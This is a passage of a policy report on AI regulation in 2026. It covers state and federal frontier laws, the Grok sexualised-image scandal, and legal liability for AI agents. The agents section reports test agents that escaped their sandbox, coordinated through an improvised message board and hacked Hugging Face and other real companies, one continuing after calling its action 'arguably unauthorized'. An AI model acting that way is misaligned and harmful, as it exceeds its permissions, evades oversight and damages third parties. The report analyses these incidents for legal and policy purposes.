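Only California's law is in force, and there is little public evidence of how well companies comply with it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyberattack ability. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a rule that a company wrote for itself. California's first incident report, due from January, will contain only anonymised totals, and the public cannot obtain the underlying reports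 through records requests.

### Washington against the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

President Donald Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal rules. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order. The final version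 covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, a limit that may help the state defend it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

A draft bill released on 4 June 2026, the Great American AI Act, revived the proposal for federal preemption. Its sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, as the states do. In return, it would have displaced, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

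Supporters of preemption can point out that a frontier model is the same product in every state. Separate state rules mean more paperwork, and the strictest large state in effect sets the rules for people in other states, who cannot vote there. Federal officials have also worried that overregulation would slow American developers. California accepts part of this reasoning, since SB 53 overrides frontier safety rules that its cities and counties have adopted since January 2025.

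Opponents reply that Congress has so far offered little in exchange. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He noted that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI supported much of the draft's substance. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

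Lawyers disagree about how serious the inconsistency is. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the same three laws as a de facto national standard. For frontier safety, the texts mostly support the second view, because a company that writes one framework, reports every incident within 72 hours and hires one auditor will meet most of what all three states require. The patchwork argument is stronger for the many other state AI laws, such as those on chatbots, and it will become stronger for frontier safety too if the next states stop copying California.

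### Voluntary review in Washington

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. According to Bullock, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing security concerns and focusing on stopping states from regulating AI, but the administration changed markedly after the announcement.

In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary government review of "covered frontier models" that can start up to 30 days before their release. The order relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The Biden administration founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

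Thirty days is long enough to run many tests, but it is also more than half the average interval between record-setting models in Epoch AI's data, so CAISI would often have several models to examine at once. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a proposal for a compulsory check before release and concludes that it would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. The same limit applies to a voluntary check. A review tied to release also comes too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face hack.

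A developer can legally decline the review, but in practice it may have less choice, because the government can apply pressure in other ways, including the export controls it used to shut down two models worldwide. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring federal approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

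The White House added a second voluntary arrangement on 29 September, when Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and a White House task force set them for four of its goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

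The accord should therefore produce auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had already argued in a September letter to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. They asked Congress for mandatory independent audits, government safety standards and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

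### Three bills in Congress

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier safety part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing the draft. Passing a bill takes much longer. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

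By early December there were three main proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable political shift.

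Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It contains no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to verify what developers do. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, supported the original version because AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argued for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

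The MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers, but it would create a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. The state laws require no such approval. In California, for example, a company publishes its assessment and releases the model, and the attorney general can sue later.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable when a model's unintended actions harm outsiders. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

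The choice between private verifiers and government evaluators depends partly on the number of frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. A private market could grow more easily if there were many more frontier companies, but verifiers who depend on developers for work have a reason to be lenient. Government testers don't have this conflict, but they need salaries and computing power that Congress may not fund.

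Timing is a weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months, a long wait given the pace of AI development that Epoch AI has measured. A shorter delay would leave less time to hire evaluators and write standards, and the EU has already had problems with duties that arrived before the standards did.

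The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Companies are also promoting alternatives. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

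### Old laws and new systems

Federal law has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" since 1938, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. CBS News (October 2026) reported that the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios (October 2026). Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and force it to change the design of its models.

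State attorneys general are taking a similar approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press (October 2026), the states claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

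The ban on deception is an open-ended standard, so it did not need rewriting when ChatGPT appeared, but a court applies it only after something has gone wrong. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation. It must first obtain an order against the company, and can then seek fines if the company breaks it.

The frontier laws may make these older powers more useful. California requires developers to publish detailed claims about how they manage risk, and a false claim can support a deception case as well as a penalty under SB 53. This liability also gives companies a reason to promise as little as the law allows.

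## Grok's sexualised images under many laws at once

Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, a chatbot available in its own app and inside X, Musk's social network. On 29 December 2025 X introduced a tool for editing pictures with Grok. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph with a short request, and Grok would publicly post an altered version. Many users asked it to put women, and sometimes children, into bikinis or sexual poses. Requests peaked at 199,612 on 2 January, according to a Peryton Intelligence analysis quoted in Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*.

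Authorities in Asia, Europe and North America took formal action within three weeks. Eleven months later, the main British and EU investigations still have no result.

### How many images

The best-known count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help classify them. It classified 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, Grok would have made about 3 million sexualised images in those eleven days. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, or an estimated 23,000 across all 4.6 million.

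These figures measure scale better than they measure abuse. CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It did not examine the prompts, the original photographs or whether anyone had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out. The estimate for children depends on only 101 images. If the sample was random, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through sampling error alone. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls all 23,000 images child sexual abuse material, but some may not meet the legal definition. The New York Times' lower count of 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days still averages 200,000 a day.

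### What X changed, and where

X first responded on 9 January by limiting Grok's image generation on X to paying users. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. X also said that, in places where it is illegal to generate images of real people in bikinis or underwear, it would stop users from doing so. The new limits applied to Grok on X but not to Grok's separate app.

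On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that images stayed available at their direct web addresses even after X removed the posts. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website. Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. SpaceX, xAI's owner, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million as it prepared to go public.

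Location-based compliance means switching a feature off only where the law forbids it. Each request to a service comes with an IP address, which identifies an internet connection. The service uses a database to match the address to a country and refuses the request if the feature is forbidden there. Some companies also check a user's billing address or app store region.

A user can defeat the location check with a VPN, which relays traffic through a computer in another country. A traveller's phone may keep an internet address from home, and a company may block a feature in one product but leave it on in another. The bigger weakness is that the check doesn't consider where the person in the picture lives. Suppose a man in a country with no relevant law uploads a photograph of a former colleague in Leeds. The block, working as designed, lets him make a sexualised image of her, and her friends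 in Leeds can see it on X. X could hide the image from British viewers, but somebody would first have to recognise it as illegal, and nothing in it shows where she lives.

There is a respectable case for restricting a feature only where it is illegal, because one country's law should not automatically decide what people elsewhere may do. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, accepts this in principle, explaining in an announcement republished as NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* that platforms can protect people in Britain without restricting users elsewhere. But X had just blocked the editing of real people's pictures for all its users, so limiting the other restriction by country was a choice. That choice made the law the only standard for that restriction, left X to decide what was illegal where, and gave no protection to people in countries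 without a suitable law until their legislators acted.

### Seven authorities, several kinds of law

| Authority | Law | First formal step | Days after launch | Outcome or latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia's communications ministry | Rules for online services | Blocked Grok, 10 January | 12 | Restored access on conditions, 1 February |
| Malaysia's communications regulator | Communications law | Blocked Grok, 11 January | 13 | Restored access, 23 January |
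| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act | Opened an investigation, 12 January | 14 | Narrowed the case on 14 October; still open |
| California's attorney general | State laws on sexual images, child abuse material and unfair business practices | Sent a cease-and-desist letter, 16 January | 18 | Gave xAI five days to show what it was doing |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened an investigation, 26 January | 28 | Undecided on 3 December |
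| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | Data-protection law | Opened an investigation, 3 February | 36 | Investigating X and xAI |
| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | EU data-protection law (GDPR) | Opened an inquiry, 17 February | 50 | Investigating X's Irish company |

French prosecutors also searched X's Paris offices on 3 February as part of a criminal investigation.

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. A government can block a chatbot quickly because it doesn't have to settle its dispute with the company first, but the block also cuts off people who use the chatbot for harmless tasks such as writing letters. Both governments restored access within about three weeks, after xAI promised safeguards. The blocks gave them brief leverage over the company but did not produce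 a ruling on its conduct.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sent California's letter two days after opening an investigation. He demanded that xAI immediately stop making and distributing the illegal images. He would have had to sue to enforce the demand, but xAI has its headquarters in the state, which makes a lawsuit a believable threat. California's new frontier safety law did not help because it addresses catastrophic risk.

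Ofcom has much stronger powers on paper. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases ask a court to make internet providers block a site. A fortnight into the investigation, officials said such a request would have to meet a high bar (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of 'high bar'*). In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok with their own accounts and devices. They also had to gather documents, and the law requires Ofcom to send X provisional findings and hear its reply before deciding.

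By October Ofcom had not issued provisional findings. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes how unverified accounts could view some pornography on X that should have been behind an age check, and how X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. The fault had little to do with Grok. Ofcom then set aside the duties specific to children, without making findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content.

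The Online Safety Act also has a gap, because it covers a chatbot only if the service lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. Ofcom can therefore more easily pursue X for spreading a picture than a separate app for making it. Data-protection law applies to both, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data whichever product alters it. But it fits the harm less well, because it mainly concerns whether a company had lawful grounds to process the photograph.

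The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission is investigating whether X did this before adding Grok's functions, and one official said X's later measures had not convinced the Commission, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. Vergnolle's study of X's risk reports suggests the Commission has a strong case. None of the three annual reports X has published mentions Grok as a risk, and one classifies the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

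X could argue that Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle examined the three forms in which the company offers Grok and concluded that each is either part of X or a related system that the company's reports should have covered. The Commission has not ruled on this after more than ten months on the case, and the US government is pressing it to enforce the DSA less strictly.

### A consensus ahead of the law

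Governments that disagree about most of AI policy agreed that Grok's sexualised images were wrong. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, called them "disgusting", and Indonesia's ministry and California's attorney general took much the same view within days. But existing laws dealt with the problem poorly. Many punished the person who shared an intimate image but barely covered the company whose tool made it. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them. Britain passed an offence of creating them in 2025 but did not bring it into force until 6 February 2026. The EU's list of banned AI practices did not mention such images.

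EU legislators happened to be working on a suitable bill already, the AI Omnibus. The Commission's draft did not ban nudification apps, but the Council and Parliament both wanted to add a ban. The Council agreed on its position on 13 March, and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March. They reached a deal on 7 May, and the prohibitions have applied since 2 December, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The prohibitions took effect 338 days after X launched the editing tool, which is very fast for the EU.

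### What the EU now forbids

The first new prohibition covers AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly artificial material. For providers, both apply in two situations:

1. The system is intended to produce such material.
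2. People can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

The second situation is the relevant one for a general-purpose tool like Grok. A provider may still develop a model that can produce nudity, but it must use safeguards such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, checking its output and responding to reports of abuse. The European Parliament and Council consider safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Like other open-ended standards, this one can keep up with the technology but leaves companies unsure how many failures a regulator will tolerate. The ban has again taken effect before its details are settled. The Commission's draft guidelines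 on it are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

A "deployer", such as a business using someone else's system, breaks the law only if it intends to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also leaves out personal, non-professional use, so if a man at home uses AI to undress a neighbour in a photograph, criminal law applies instead. The law makes exceptions for some medical uses, for police work and for testing whether a system can produce child abuse material, which developers need to do to comply.

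The ban does not cover cartoonish pictures, or realistic ones in which a person is partly undressed but the intimate parts are hidden and there is no explicit activity. It therefore leaves out most unwanted pictures of adults in bikinis, although pictures like these started the scandal that led to the ban and CCDH counted them in its 3 million. Legislators had to protect free expression, and nudity is easier to define than humiliation. Data-protection law and national laws on image rights may still help the people in those pictures.

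Enforcement has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) describes research that found nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites still online in the EU on 2 December. The tenth, which was under Estonian law, seemed to have gone. The ten had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. One day is too short to judge the ban, but it will remain difficult to enforce against websites run from outside the EU. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools. It can also enforce the ban directly where an AI system is embedded in a very large platform, as Grok is in X.

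### Would a common rule have worked faster?

National authorities acted faster. Indonesia acted in 12 days, while the Commission took 28 days to open a case under the DSA, already a common rule for 27 countries, and has not finished it. Writing a new rule took the EU most of a year even with a bill at hand, and a worldwide agreement would have taken longer. X announced its main restrictions four days after the first block and two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. This timing suggests that pressure from several governments at once had some effect, although bad publicity may have mattered just as much.

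But the 3 million images CCDH reported existed before any of these authorities took formal action. Only a duty to build safeguards before launch could have prevented them, and a common rule has a real advantage over separate national ones here. If the main markets had all required Grok to refuse the same requests, X would have had little reason to list the places where the pictures were illegal, and a VPN would have been much less useful. Seven authorities would also not have had to examine the same events under different laws.

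The DSA weakens this argument, since it already required X to assess its risks in advance and X left Grok out of the assessment. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new provisions or vigorous enforcement of those it has. The new ban improves on the DSA in one respect. It applies to the tool itself, so a regulator can test whether Grok produces a forbidden picture without first arguing about the scope of a risk report. Other countries could adopt the same test and keep their own emergency powers. They would probably agree quickly on images of child abuse but take much longer to agree on images of people in bikinis.

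## Who answers when an AI agent breaks the law

Every sexualised picture that Grok made began with a person's request, so there was always somebody to blame besides the company. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by operating computers themselves, had broken into real companies' systems without being asked to. Both companies had been testing how well their models could hack, and all the targets were supposed to be artificial.

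### What the companies disclosed, and when

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, in an environment that should have had no open internet access. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that got stuck left messages for one another, found ways onto the internet and looked for the answers at Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to a technical report OpenAI published in August. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, puts the number of agents involved at about 700, while 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives about 1,200.

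OpenAI had received warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that responders traced to the ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff decided not to stop the test, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. After the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in began.

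Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that the agents were probably its own.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents involving three different models. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had left them connected. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data.

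| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main intrusions | 11 to 13 July | From April |
| Developer made the connection | 20 July | 24 July |
| Developer notified the victims | 20 July (Hugging Face) | 27 July (two of three reached) |
| Developer told the public | 21 July | 30 July |

These dates come from the developers. OpenAI asked the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate report on how the models behaved. But neither of the two companies Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Without Anthropic's review, they might never have known they had a claim against anyone.

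More incidents soon came to light. British researchers reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents during tests that involved real outside systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*). At a US Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley listed attacks on American government departments, the Australian government, companies and universities.

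### A hypothetical claim from Lyon

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer in California releases a new model. A software company in Texas builds a research agent on it, and a market researcher in Chicago asks the agent to compare the prices of online photo storage. The agent cannot find the prices of a small company in Lyon, so it breaks into that company's systems and damages a database. The Lyon company spends €300,000 on repairs, and several hundred of its customers lose family photographs.

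The developer can argue that the Texas company gave the agent too much freedom. The Texas company can reply that the model did something it had never done in tests. The researcher can say that they only asked for a list of prices. All three may be partly right, which is a problem for the company in Lyon, because perhaps none of them did anything bad enough to be liable alone.

### Criminal law and the missing intent

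A prosecutor would start with the laws against hacking. The Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to punish intentional unauthorised access to a computer. The French offence requires "fraudulent" access, meaning the intruder knew they had no right to be there. French prosecutors could open a case because the damage happened in France, but they would struggle to find anybody who meant to break in.

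American law has the same difficulty. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a CFAA charge for these incidents under current law.

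Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face hack would read like an indictment with a confession attached if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". American courts can hold a company guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work for the company's benefit, because they attribute the employee's intent to the employer. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it has no intent that a court could attribute to the company. Some of the text in OpenAI's logs would be damning if a person had written it. For example, one agent generated "This is arguably unauthorized" while preparing the attack, then continued.

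Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this, and that after several incidents the next one is "knowing". This is a good argument about blame, but it doesn't quite meet the CFAA's test. A company may know that its agents sometimes hack other companies without knowing that one of them is about to break into a photo business in Lyon. Criminal lawyers usually call that recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway.

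Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the test. On 1 October they announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to 葉, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Murphy says executives could go to prison. But "should have known" is normally the test for negligence, and many lawyers would object to imprisoning people for carelessness. Bailey also doubts that changing the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to apply equally to every technology.

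### Negligence and the warning signs

Negligence does not require intent. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and caused harm it could have foreseen. The warnings in May and June therefore matter a great deal. OpenAI says in its technical report that the leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant the message board was. A court might not accept this, because one team's knowledge can count against the whole company.

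California made foreseeability central to its case when it sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The suit also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that endangers the community. It wants court-ordered changes and the return of any profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, so the court-ordered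 changes matter much more.

OpenAI says California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That claim makes the harm look more foreseeable, but it could also help the company, because a court may judge reasonable care partly by what the rest of the industry does. American judges can still find an industry's usual practice inadequate. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for a loss in a storm because their boats had no working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time.

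Anthropic's incidents may be easier negligence cases. Its agents got out through an open connection, and Anthropic acknowledges in its own report that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the logs would have helped. A judge can understand these ordinary precautions without knowing much about AI. But Anthropic and Irregular would probably dispute which of them should have taken them.

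The company in Lyon would find it much harder to prove what went wrong, because the logs and the engineers are in the United States. A California court could order the defendants to hand over documents before trial. California also passed a law last year that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

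Victims do not always want to sue. On 31 July the head of Hugging Face, Clement Delangue, said there should be a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes, but Hugging Face would not take legal action at that time, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed the first notable suit against OpenAI on 29 September. It says it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the incident, and it wants a court order against further hacking. OpenAI calls the case meritless, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. No court has yet decided who is liable for an agent's hack, and Anthropic warns that the question is open, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI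 Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

### Product liability and the EU's two directives

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for damage that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. The EU's first Product Liability Directive dates from 1985, and lawyers argued for decades over whether it covered software. The new directive expressly includes software and AI systems. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service in the EU after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date.

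A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. They can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. This helps people who could never explain how a model with billions of parameters went wrong. A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time. After the incidents of 2026, a developer would struggle to prove that about hacking in general.

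The company in Lyon could not claim under the directive, however, because only individuals can. The company's customers could probably claim the cost of restoring their photographs if the company had no backup, since the directive covers the destruction of data that people do not use professionally.

They might then face another obstacle if the Texas company sells its agent only in the United States, because it can argue that it never put the product on the EU market. An agent can do damage anywhere with an internet connection, whereas a defective toaster rarely harms anyone in a country where no one has sold or used it. The directive adapted the law to software without fully solving this problem.

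The same limit probably excludes the test incidents. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as "released", but OpenAI's account suggests it never reached a customer.

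A second EU law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, might have helped the company in Lyon. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault, which businesses can bring as well as individuals. If a claimant showed that a defendant had breached a duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. They could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October.

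The loss of the directive matters, but it is easy to exaggerate. A price-comparison agent would not have counted as high-risk, so the company in Lyon could not have used the disclosure rule, and it would still have had to prove fault. Without the directive, it has to rely on French law, under which courts since 1930 have held the keeper of a thing liable for the damage it causes, regardless of fault. Whether an AI agent is a "thing" is unsettled, and so is who counts as the keeper of one that runs on a developer's servers under a user's instructions.

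### Whose courts and whose law

The company in Lyon could sue in France. EU rules mostly let each country decide when its courts can hear a case against a defendant from outside the EU, and French rules allow a claim where the damage occurred. The EU's Rome II Regulation determines which country's law governs such disputes, and it's normally the law of the country where the damage happened. Here that would be French law, though the defendants could argue for German law if the damaged database was on a server in Frankfurt. Product liability claims have a separate rule that depends partly on where the manufacturer marketed the product.

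A claimant who wins in France might still be unable to collect the money. If the Texas company has no money or property in Europe, the claimant must ask an American court to recognise the French judgment. No treaty between the EU and the United States makes recognition automatic, and a judge can refuse if the French court's connection to the defendant looks too weak. A large developer with European customers is easier to collect from, so claimants have a reason to pursue it even if the Texas company was more at fault.

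The company could instead sue in the United States, where the courts certainly have jurisdiction over the defendants. It would gain access to more evidence but would have to pay American lawyers, whose fees could exceed the €300,000 it lost. The defendants could also argue that the case belongs in France. A dispute of this size would probably end in a modest settlement or no claim.

### Four proposed remedies

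Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm its agent causes even if no one was careless. American courts already treat some dangerous activities this way, such as blasting with explosives. Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft in Congress, would similarly make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Strict liability would spare the company in Lyon most of the argument about intent and warning signs, and it would put the cost on the developer, who is best able to make the model safer.

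Opponents worry that developers would hold back useful products. Several Republican senators at the hearing were more concerned about falling behind China. The first objection is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot supervise what strangers build with it. It is much weaker for tests inside a company's laboratory, where the developer controls everything. Even a strict American law might not help foreign victims. American courts presume that federal statutes do not apply abroad unless Congress clearly says so, and the company in Lyon suffered its loss in France.

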